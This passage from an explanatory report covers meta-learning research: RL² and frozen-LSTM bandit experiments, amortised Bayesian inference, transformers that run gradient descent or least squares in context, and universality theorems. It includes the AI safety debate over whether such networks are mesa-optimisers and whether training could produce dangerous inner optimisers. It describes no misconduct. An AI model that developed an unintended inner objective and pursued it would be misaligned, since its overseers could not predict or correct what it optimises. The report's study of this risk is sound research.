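These are average total rewards over 1,000 new games. RL² matched or slightly beat the designed algorithms in the shorter games, which was possible because most of those algorithms are designed for very long games. In the largest setting, it fell about 25 points behind the Gittins index. The same architecture reached the Gittins score when it was trained to imitate that method's choices. This is unusually direct evidence of a gap between what a network can express and what a training method finds, since suitable weights existed and supervised training could find them, but reinforcement learning had not.

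RL² showed a similar pattern in random environments with ten states and five actions. It beat all the designed algorithms when it had ten attempts at each environment, scoring 156 against 150 for the next best. With 100 attempts it fell behind the best designed algorithm, scoring 1,914 against 1,974.

The researchers also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes from images alone. In new mazes, successful first attempts took 52 steps on average and successful second attempts took 39, so the agent was using what it had seen on the first attempt. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights.

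### Learning with the learning rate set to zero

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether learning continued without weight changes. For bandits, they used a network with 48 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which are similar to gated recurrent units. Its inputs were the last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull. They trained it on 20,000 two-armed games of 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to 0 and tested it on 300 new games. They reset the activations before each game.

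The researchers measured regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses by not always pulling the better arm. The frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than the Gittins index. These results average the five best of 100 training configurations, which the researchers selected on separate test games. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. Because the weights were fixed and the activations were reset before each game, the improvement within a game had to come from the effect of past rewards on the activations.

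The learned procedure also suited the training tasks. In one experiment, nine of eleven arms always gave a reward of 1 and a hidden target arm gave 5. The last arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identified the target. Pulling this arm first yields only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random guess among the other ten, but it lets the agent collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls. The network learned this strategy, whereas standard Thompson sampling and UCB aren't designed to use such a clue. Specialisation could also hurt performance, as networks trained on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always added up to 1 did worse on independent arms.

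In another experiment, the payoff probabilities changed during the game, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The frozen network adjusted faster in the games where they changed quickly. Its effective learning rate therefore varied from game to game, although the learning rate of the outer training was 0.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based decision-making. A model-free learner repeats actions that have led to reward, while a model-based learner uses knowledge of what its actions lead to and can plan ahead.

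In the version Wang and colleagues used, the first action leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B 25% of the time. The second action has the opposite odds. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which state is better changes from game to game. Suppose an agent takes the first action, lands in B, the less likely state, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner will tend to repeat the first action. A model-based learner will switch to the second, which is more likely to lead back to B.

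The frozen network switched, as a model-based learner would, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. But Wang and colleagues cautioned that a model-free system with a suitable representation of its situation can show the same pattern, and they suspected that their network worked this way. Because the transition odds never changed between games, the weights could hold a fixed rule such as "if B is the rewarding state, take the second action". The network would then only have to track in its activations which state was rewarding, and wouldn't need to plan.

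Their last experiment adapted a study of monkeys by the psychologist Harry Harlow. The agent saw two unfamiliar images, one of which always brought a reward and the other a penalty. A successful agent had to guess on the first trial, but from the second on it always chose the rewarded image. Training could produce this inner learner, but not reliably. Even with the best training settings, only 26% of runs with a single LSTM and 43% of runs with two stacked LSTMs reached the maximum score.

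In 2018 Wang, Botvinick and others proposed that the brain learns in a similar way. In their hypothesis, the dopamine system acts as the outer training by slowly adjusting connections in the prefrontal cortex, and activity in the prefrontal cortex then runs a second, faster learning algorithm. They used recurrent networks to simulate several experiments on people and monkeys, and again found that the networks kept learning after their weights were fixed.

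### Predicting a coin with two counters

The best possible inner learner can be very simple. Suppose a coin's chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and four tosses give heads, heads, heads, tails. A coin with chance θ produces this sequence with probability θ³(1 − θ). We can weight each possible θ by this probability and average to get the chance that the next toss is heads:

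∫ θ⁴(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, the answer is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). An optimal predictor therefore needs only two counters, one for heads and one for tails. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so there are 2,047 possible histories of up to ten tosses but only 66 possible pairs of counts.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why meta-training should lead to this predictor. Out of a million training coins, about 50,000 will produce the sequence above, and about 33,000 of those will come up heads next. The network's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. To minimise its average penalty after this history, it must give heads a probability of two in three, the observed frequency. Coins that favour heads are more likely to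 produce three heads in four tosses, so the training data already give them the extra weight that Bayes' rule requires. The network never receives θ and doesn't have to calculate with it.

This is called amortised Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with probabilities for the possible tasks and updates them as evidence arrives, which can require a lot of computation. Meta-training does most of that computation in advance, so the trained network needs little for each prediction.

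As a test, Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states along the two directions of greatest variation, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the one for a pair of counters.

The argument assumes that the network can express the optimal predictor and that training reaches it. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption very strong. The difficulty of meeting it depends partly on the tasks. Learning to predict coin flips is easy because many histories call for the same prediction. In the worst case, every history needs a different response, so the number of responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

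They also argue that meta-training can happen without a designer preparing separate tasks. A system with finite memory, learning from one endless stream of data, must keep returning to some memory state. Each stretch of data between two returns then acts like a separate task that starts from the same memory. They warn that what such a system meta-learns is hard to control, and regard the possible undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety.

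### Comparing trained networks with optimal ones

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this theory on 14 tasks for which they could compute the optimal solution: ten prediction tasks, such as predicting coin flips, and four two-armed bandits. They trained ten LSTM networks on each task, using sequences of 20 steps. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same solution.

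The researchers then compared the networks' internal states with those of the optimal agents. For the coin task, this meant translating between the network's activations and the two counts. They trained a separate small network for each direction and checked whether an agent gave the right output when put in the translated state. Translating from the trained networks to the optimal agents worked well on all the tasks, but the reverse sometimes failed. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than the tasks require. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but might leave a network in different states.

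A good translation of states doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to count, because on the bandit tasks the researchers could translate the states of untrained networks about as well. They suggest that a large random recurrent network tends to produce a different pattern of activations for each history, which preserves the information even though the network doesn't use it. The match in outputs is therefore the more important evidence.

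All 14 tasks were simple enough to have a known solution, and Mikulik and colleagues note that networks may not reach the optimum on harder ones. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) still treats it as an important question whether meta-trained networks can approach the Bayesian solution at all, or whether they mostly behave in ways that Bayesian theory describes poorly.

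### The dispute on LessWrong

In 2020 Adam Scholl wrote about this research on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, drawing on an interview with Matt Botvinick, who was then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and had worked on both of Wang's papers. Botvinick had described a second learning algorithm that emerged unplanned and seemed to require only a system with memory, reinforcement learning to train its weights, and a series of related tasks. Scholl saw this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimisation, and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce it.

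Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was very basic reinforcement learning theory. When part of the situation is hidden, a good policy has to depend on past observations, and in a bandit problem this means exploring first and exploiting later. He accepted that one could call this a learning algorithm in the activations, but objected that readers were treating the result as important new evidence when anyone who knew the theory would have predicted it.

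Evan Hubinger agreed that the result was not new, and said that it showed nothing about the models' internal structure, so it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimisation. This puzzled Scholl, because *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on which Hubinger was lead author, had said that the two 2016 studies came closer than any other machine learning research to producing mesa-optimisers.

Scholl also pointed to the two-step task, where the network had behaved like a model-based planner, and asked how RL² could find its way through mazes so reliably without some kind of search. The two-step result is weak support, since Wang and colleagues suspected a model-free explanation. The maze results are also inconclusive, because an agent can explore a maze by moving through it and remembering where it has been, without comparing possible routes internally. Shah replied that if "search" is broad enough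 to cover every system that learns quickly, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and these experiments can't be evidence for or against that.

Another commenter suggested that the networks might be using a crude rule, such as usually repeating whichever choice had recently given the most reward. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this rule would be suboptimal and would need hardly any memory. He cited work by Ortega and colleagues, among others, to support the view that the networks perform amortised Bayesian inference. On this view, their activations track the quantities an optimal agent needs, and a fairly simple decision rule can then use them.

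Gwern's reply is compatible with Hubinger's point, since two counters and a formula don't search. As with parity, a network that looks up the best action for each set of counts could behave just like one that searches for it. The comparison by Mikulik and colleagues wouldn't distinguish them, because it covered memory states and outputs but not how a network computes an action within a step. Shah's argument explains why an inner learner should appear under these conditions, and the experiments confirm that training can find one, but neither shows how likely training is to produce an inner optimiser.

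### From bandits to language agents

Researchers now often call this kind of learning in-context reinforcement learning, particularly when transformers do it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that follows the field up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, still describes RL² as combining slow changes to weights with fast changes to activations. It also notes that the incentive to explore is only implicit in the objective of maximising reward over several attempts.

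Researchers have also applied this approach to language models. Gwern's *'meta-learning' directory* lists *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang et al., 2025) and a 2025 report by Metz on start-ups that build copies of Amazon and Gmail so that AI agents can learn to use the internet. An agent that trains by reinforcement learning on many such sites, and keeps a record of its actions in its input, meets all three of Botvinick's conditions. By Shah's argument, we should expect it to adapt to an unfamiliar site while its weights stay fixed, if adapting in this way earned more reward in training.

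## Transformers that fit a regression while reading their input

The experiments on recurrent agents showed that a network can learn with its weights fixed, but they revealed little about which algorithm it runs. That is easier to study with linear regression, because several well-known algorithms solve it and give different predictions when examples are few or noisy. Researchers can train a transformer on regression problems and check which algorithm its predictions match. In the simplest case, they have also compared the trained weights with weights they designed by hand to carry out gradient descent.

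### Attention and the gradient step

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. An attention layer adds information from other tokens to each token. Three weight matrices convert every token into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with each key, and uses these scores to weight the values it adds. Standard attention first applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, while linear attention uses the raw scores. A layer can contain several sets of these matrices, called heads. Transformers usually alternate attention with small ordinary networks (MLPs) that process each token separately.

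von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which one head of linear attention does the same computation as one step of gradient descent. Each labelled example is a token that contains both xᵢ and yᵢ, and the new input x* has a token with 0 in place of the label. Apart from a change of sign, the matrices pick out xᵢ as the key, x* as the query and yᵢ as the value. With a scaling factor η, the layer's output for the new input is

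η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x*).

Now take the linear model ŷ = w · x, start it at w = 0, and use half the summed squared error as the loss. The gradient at this point is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η moves w to η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The model's prediction w · x* is then the same as the layer's output. (The original version averages the loss over the examples, which only rescales η.)

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.1. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the layer outputs 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. One step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for the new input is also 1 × 3 = 3.

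To allow further steps, the layer also updates the labelled tokens. It subtracts the model's new prediction for each example from that example's label, which turns the examples into (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. A second gradient step gives the same answer by moving w to 1.5. A third step gives 5.25. Each step halves the distance to 6, the correct answer for y = 2x. The updated labels hold the model's current error on each example, and no token stores w.

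With softmax, the scores 3 and 6 would become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would output 3.9. If the values are the labels, the output is a weighted average of 2 and 4, so no scores can bring it above 4. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a trained layer with a single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step. Their analysis suggests that two heads can come close, because subtracting one head's output from the other's roughly cancels the distortion.

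### What a trained layer computes

The construction needs only one layer per step, making it far smaller than the networks in the earlier universality theorems. To test whether training produces it, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten input dimensions and ten examples each. Each problem was new and had its own randomly drawn weight vector. For comparison, they searched for the learning rate that worked best for a single gradient step over 10,000 problems. On 10,000 test problems, the layer and the gradient step had the same average error and made almost the same predictions.

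The researchers then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After a rescaling that doesn't affect what the layer computes, the two sets of matrices looked alike. Averaging them gave a layer that worked as well as either. This is much stronger evidence about mechanism than that from the bandit experiments, in which researchers could compare only memory states and outputs.

The trained layer also fails in the same way as the gradient step. Both have a learning rate that suits the training problems, so they do badly on larger inputs. In the example above, suppose the inputs are 3 and 6 and the labels 6 and 12. The rule is still y = 2x, but one step with η = 0.1 now moves w to 9. When the researchers scaled each update by 0.75, the error kept falling over 50 successive applications of either method, although training had covered only one.

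Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and the trained networks seem to have learned to reduce this imbalance from layer to layer. GD++, the researchers' modified algorithm, does this by transforming the inputs at every step. It matched the networks closely once the researchers had tuned a learning rate and one other number for each layer. In a network whose five layers each had their own weights, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked with the same simple rescaling, so the evidence for that network comes mainly from its behaviour.

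In these experiments, each token contained both an input and its label, unlike tokens in ordinary text. When inputs and labels alternated as separate tokens, a two-layer network took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step instead of two. Just before the network's error dropped, its first layer became sensitive to the token that followed each input. The first layer probably learned to copy each label into the token for its input, which left only the second layer to take a gradient step.

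Adding an MLP before the attention layer lets the network fit curves. On the sine waves from the MAML experiments, a trained transformer behaved almost exactly like a network that has meta-trained features and takes one gradient step on its last layer. This resembles the feature reuse that Raghu and colleagues found in image classifiers.

### Proofs about training

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why a single layer learns this solution. When a linear attention layer is trained on random linear regression problems, weights that carry out one gradient step with a suitable learning rate achieve the lowest possible training loss. The paper improves on the construction by showing that it is optimal, but training doesn't always reach an optimum.

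In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) studied one layer of linear attention trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that the layer's weights converge to a global minimum, even though the loss isn't convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck. The trained layer takes one gradient step, with a correction for how much the inputs vary in each direction.

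The proof assumes that training averages over infinitely many problems, that inputs and weight vectors follow normal distributions, that labels contain no noise, and that the starting weights are small and have a particular form. Of the results in this report, this one comes closest to proving that outer training reaches an inner learner, but it covers only one layer without softmax, and the learner that training reaches is weak. Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained layer copes with some changes to the regression problems but is brittle when the input distribution changes.

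With d input dimensions and N examples, all drawn from standard normal distributions, a single step at the best learning rate leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) of the variance in the answers unexplained. For 20 dimensions and 40 examples this is 21/61, or about 34%, whereas solving the equations exactly would leave no error.

### Larger transformers and least squares

Standard transformers do far better than this. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on the same kind of problem in 20 dimensions. Training took 500,000 steps, with 64 new problems at each step. On a scale where always predicting 0 scores an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, which finds the w with the smallest total squared error, reaches 0 after 20. They also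 tested using the average of the products yᵢxᵢ as w, which is one gradient step from 0, and it did much worse than the transformer.

Memorising training problems can't explain the network's accuracy. It was trained on problems with 32 million weight vectors, but using the closest one to a new vector would still give an error of around 0.2. The network also remained accurate when the labelled inputs all came from one region of the input space and the new input came from another, where a method that looks for similar examples would have failed. It was less accurate when the researchers changed the scale of the inputs, and its error after 40 examples rose to 0.58 when the inputs were three times larger than in training. Least squares works at any scale, so the network had learned an approximation of it that holds near the training data.

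Outer training didn't find even this solution easily. In 50 dimensions, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps of ordinary training, but it came close to the optimum when Garg and colleagues began with inputs that varied in only five dimensions and gradually added the rest. Suitable weights existed in both cases, but training reached them only when the dimensions were added gradually.

The same approach worked for other types of function:

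| Functions to learn | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of designed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 3 of 20 inputs relevant | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training a network of that type) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |

Lasso is a form of regression that favours weight vectors with many zeros, and XGBoost is a widely used program for fitting decision trees. The comparison for trees is a little unfair to XGBoost, because the transformer had trained on trees that depend only on whether each input is positive or negative. When XGBoost was given that information, its error fell to 0.31, still well above the transformer's. No one knows what algorithm the transformer uses for trees.

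*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) investigated which algorithm transformers use for linear functions by testing them on examples that don't fully determine the function. Suppose the only example has the inputs (1, 1) and the label 2. The weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it exactly. Least squares conventionally picks the shortest one, (1, 1), and a trained 16-layer transformer's predictions on eight-dimensional problems were consistent with the same rule.

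With noisy labels, the transformer matched ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w to the total squared error. The λ that best fitted the transformer's behaviour was the Bayes-optimal value, the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. This agrees with Ortega and colleagues' theory that meta-training pushes a network towards the Bayesian solution for its training tasks.

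The algorithm a transformer most resembled depended on its depth. Transformers with eight or more layers matched least squares, while those with two to four were closest to ridge regression, even when the data had no noise. A single layer was closest to one step of gradient descent, but the match was poor. Differences between the networks may explain why von Oswald and colleagues found a near-perfect match. Akyürek and colleagues used softmax attention and put inputs and labels in separate tokens, and von Oswald and colleagues found that both choices made it harder for a single layer to carry out a gradient step.

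Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a trained transformer. They froze it and trained small separate networks, called probes, to read quantities from its activations. In a four-dimensional problem, the probes could read the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ at around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector at around layer 12. Gradient descent and ridge regression both use that sum to compute the weight vector, so this order is consistent with either method. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary, and a probe can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

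### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that trained transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer to be using gradient descent. They read out a prediction after each layer and compared it with Newton's method, an iterative way to invert a matrix. Each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match each extra layer. The transformers also did well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than others, which slows gradient descent considerably.

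For the two examples from before, the least-squares weight is Σ xᵢyᵢ divided by Σ xᵢ², or 10/5 = 2. Newton's method can find 1/5 without dividing, by repeatedly replacing an estimate m with m(2 − 5m). Starting from m = 0.1, the estimates are 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. Multiplying each by 10 gives a weight, and the predictions for the input 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.625 and 5.98. These match the predictions after one, two, four and eight steps of gradient descent. In this example, each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it, so a layer that did three iterations would multiply that number by eight.

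A match with a few gradient steps is therefore also a match with fewer Newton iterations, and a single dataset can't distinguish between the candidate algorithms. For example, ridge regression with λ = 5 gives a weight of 10/(5 + 5) = 1 here, so it also predicts 3. Researchers have to compare algorithms over many datasets, and even then they test only the algorithms they thought to include. Newton's method fits the deep transformers better than plain gradient descent does, but neither has the kind of direct evidence from the weights that exists for a single linear layer.

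*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), a follow-up led by von Oswald, used a training setup closer to that of language models. Each training sequence had its own hidden linear rule, which turned each state into the next with some noise. The transformers had to predict every next state, and no tokens were marked as inputs or labels. Inside the trained networks, the researchers found early layers that joined neighbouring states into pairs and later layers that used gradient-based steps to fit the rule. The same networks could do ordinary regression from examples without retraining. The researchers also designed a "mesa-layer", which solves the least-squares problem outright, and reported gains on synthetic data and in early tests on language.

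### Constructions for many algorithms

Transformers with fixed weights can express more than linear regression. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) constructed transformers that carry out ridge regression, Lasso and gradient descent on small neural networks. They also constructed transformers that choose among several such algorithms, in one case by running them on part of the data, measuring their errors on the rest, and using the one that did best. Trained transformers in their experiments also adapted to mixtures of problems that call for different algorithms, but the selection procedure described here comes from the construction.

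A transformer that imitates an optimisation algorithm inherits that algorithm's weaknesses, and gradient descent has general guarantees mainly for convex problems such as linear regression. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, got around this with a fixed set of features that can approximate every function in a broad class as a weighted sum. Their transformer then only needs to find the weights for the function at hand, which it does by approximately solving a Lasso problem on the examples in its input. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its average squared error is at most

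√(1/N) + n/L + C/n,

where N is the number of examples, n the number of features, L the number of layers and C a measure of how varied the functions are. If C is 100, getting each term down to 0.1 takes 100 examples, 1,000 features and 10,000 layers. The theorem doesn't address whether training would produce such a transformer.

The algorithm can also come from the input. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that a two-layer softmax attention network with frozen weights can reproduce any algorithm that a single attention head can carry out, such as a gradient step, if the prompt encodes that head's weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) let a prompt describe a "virtual" neural network, which a small transformer runs. Approximating a β-times differentiable function of p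 variables with an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−p/(2β)) prompt tokens. With β = 2 and an error of 0.01, that is about 100,000 tokens for ten variables and 10⁵⁰ for 100 variables. The tokens in this theory are arbitrary lists of numbers, which a user can't supply by typing words.

### Random transformers are universal too

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) studied the extreme case of this idea in *Fixed Universal Transformers*. They call a transformer universal for a class if it can reproduce the outputs of every transformer in the class, for inputs of any length, when only its input embedding changes. The embedding is the matrix that turns each input token into the list of numbers the layers operate on. The attention matrices stay fixed. The fixed part acts like a universal Turing machine, which runs whatever program it is given, and the embedding contains the program.

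Their first construction uses attention matrices of zeros and ones. The embedding holds blocks of numbers that encode the target's weights, and each layer of the universal transformer picks out the blocks it needs. They then proved that this careful design isn't necessary. If the attention matrices are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, the transformer is universal with probability 1, provided it is wide enough. A suitable embedding fails to exist only if the random numbers satisfy certain exact equations, which has probability 0.

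The required width depends heavily on the number of heads. With one head, it grows in proportion to the number of layers. With several, the embedding needs separate space for every sequence of heads that information could pass through, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. The network that Garg and colleagues trained had 12 layers, 8 heads and 256-dimensional tokens. For a target of that size, the paper's formula gives a universal transformer with about 23 trillion numbers per token, though the theorem covers only transformers without MLPs and so wouldn't apply to that network exactly. The researchers also proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that copies the target's attention patterns.

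Gradient descent can find useful embeddings in at least some cases. Liu and colleagues kept the attention matrices fixed and trained embeddings for two tasks, checking whether parentheses balance and following a chain of references through a sequence. Both the sparse and the random transformers reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Zhong and Andreas (2024) had earlier found that random transformers could perform many basic tasks when only the embedding and output layers were trained.

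This weakens universality as evidence that training has produced an inner optimiser. Universality would support that hypothesis only if we were less likely to observe it when the hypothesis was false. But a sufficiently wide transformer is universal in this sense before any training, and nearly every change to its weights leaves it universal. If universality were a reason to suspect an optimiser in a trained transformer, it would be an equally good reason to suspect one in a transformer with random weights. Depending on the embedding, the same random transformer can reproduce targets that learn, targets that search and targets that always give the same answer.

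Universality removes one argument for safety, that a transformer couldn't run a given algorithm because its architecture is too limited. Researchers have to examine a particular trained model to find evidence that it does run the algorithm. They did this when they compared the weights in a single attention layer, and the comparison would have been informative even without a theorem that the layer could express a gradient step.

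### In-context learning in language models

Training a transformer only on regression problems is very different from training it to predict text. von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models might learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only part of a more complex process. Garg and colleagues left open how far language models use such algorithms.

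One reason for doubt is that a language model may recognise a task instead of learning it. Garg and colleagues cite work by Min and others, who found tasks on which language models still do well when the labels in the prompt are random. A gradient step on random labels would pull the predictions towards noise. In those cases, the prompt probably identifies a task the model already knows how to perform. But Garg and colleagues also cite Rong's examples of language models picking up unfamiliar tasks from the prompt, so recognition can't be the whole explanation.

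In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model. They gave LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the same examples either in its prompt or as training data for gradient descent. The two methods changed its output probabilities differently, and how they compared varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They also responded differently to the order of the examples. A linear attention layer of the kind von Oswald and colleagues constructed ignores order, because it adds up one term per example. Shen and colleagues also argued that the hand-constructed weights have properties that the weights of real language models lack. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

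*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined earlier evidence for the hypothesis, namely similarities between the changes that prompts and gradient descent produce inside language models. The researchers found comparable similarity scores in untrained models, which can't learn in context. Mikulik and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they could translate the states of untrained recurrent networks. Deutch, Magar and colleagues also pointed to a structural mismatch between in-context learning and gradient descent. When a transformer reads examples, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Ordinary gradient descent sends error signals down from the output, so a change to a low layer depends on all the layers above. A variant of gradient descent without this dependence resembled in-context learning more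 closely.

These tests are evidence against the claim that language models in general imitate ordinary training on their prompts. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea that some layers fit a small linear model to features of the text, because that would look quite different from updating all of a model's weights.

### The dispute over mesa-optimisers

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", citing Hubinger and colleagues for the term. To qualify, a transformer must search for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. The trained transformers arguably do this, because gradient descent counts as an optimiser when engineers use it to train a network, and these layers do the same computation on a smaller problem. The options are the possible weight vectors w, and the objective is squared error on the examples in the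 input.

Critics reply that the network doesn't represent the objective. The layer computes a sum of products that happens to be the gradient of squared error. Nothing in the network can calculate the gradient of an arbitrary loss, so nobody could give it a different loss to minimise. If we wanted to minimise the sum of absolute errors instead, a step of 0.1 in the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4) would move w to 0.3, and the prediction would be 0.9 instead of 3. No setting in the trained layer produces this result, because the new gradient depends on the sign of each error but not its size. The critics argue that if a fixed formula counts as optimisation whenever some objective fits it, then every program is an optimiser, since one can always invent an objective that the program's actual behaviour maximises.

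That objection is strongest for a single layer. One step from 0 predicts a sum of the example labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that statisticians call this method kernel smoothing. The layer doesn't compare alternatives. A stack of layers comes closer to the definition, because each layer starts from the errors left by the previous one. In the worked example, these errors go from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and then to 0.5 and 1, so half the summed squared error falls from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625. The network holds the errors needed to compute its loss, but it never adds up their squares. It also can't keep taking steps until the loss is low enough, because the number of layers fixes the number of steps.

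It is also unclear how much flexibility the critics should require. A transformer might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or a researcher might be able to change its loss by editing one number. It would be hard to say at what point such a network starts to contain an optimiser that one can redirect. The selection procedure that Bai and colleagues constructed arguably meets the definition better than a gradient step does, since it compares several candidate predictors by their measured errors. If deep transformers invert a matrix by Newton's method, they may be further from meeting it, because they calculate the answer by a formula, much as Gaussian elimination calculates a parity subset without comparing candidates.

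For AI safety, what a network optimises matters more than whether it is called an optimiser. The worry about inner optimisers is mainly about systems that choose outputs for their effects on the world. Squared error on the examples in a prompt measures only how well a line fits them, and a network that minimises it has no reason to acquire resources or influence anyone. The regression experiments therefore give no direct evidence of the dangerous kind of inner optimiser. They do undercut one reason for dismissing it, the belief that an optimisation procedure is too complicated for gradient descent to build inside a network. A single attention layer can carry out one step of such a procedure, and ordinary training produces a layer that does so.

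## Meta-training for a learner that works on any task

Each transformer in the regression experiments learned to fit one family of functions. Engineers use the same gradient descent algorithm on handwriting, house prices and protein structures, and the universality theorems imply that a network can contain a learner at least as general. Several groups have tried to produce such a learner by meta-training on a wider range of tasks.

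### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

For *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) needed far more tasks than existing collections offer, so they generated them from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each task had its own random matrix, which replaced every pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels, and its own random relabelling, which might turn every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 0. There are 3,628,800 ways to rearrange ten labels, so a network can't determine the label of a scrambled digit from a new task without labelled examples from the same task. A transformer received one task's images in order, each with the correct label of the previous image, and predicted the label of the current one.

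What the transformer learned depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them, so its predictions on those tasks were good from the first image and didn't improve with more examples. With more tasks, its predictions improved as it read examples, but only on tasks from training, so it was probably identifying which known task it faced. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, its predictions also improved on new tasks, even when the images came from a different dataset.

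To measure how far this went, the researchers meta-trained several methods on tasks made from MNIST alone. They then gave each method 99 labelled images from a new task and had it predict the label of the 100th. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
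| SGD, one step per image | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |

VSML is an earlier design that shares weights in a way meant to make the learner general. The transformer did nearly as well without that kind of weight sharing, and it beat SGD on all five datasets although it was meta-trained only on digits. The comparison somewhat favours the transformer, because SGD saw each image only once, whereas engineers normally go through a dataset many times. All the methods did badly on photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues first converted the images into features, using a network trained on ordinary photographs.

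This learner is general in a limited sense. It accepts only inputs of one size and a fixed set of labels. The researchers note that standard learning algorithms often process millions of examples, which is still difficult for a network that has to hold them all in its activations. The learner's tasks also all derive from one dataset, whereas *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) meta-trains on several small datasets from different domains.

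### Memory, and a long wait

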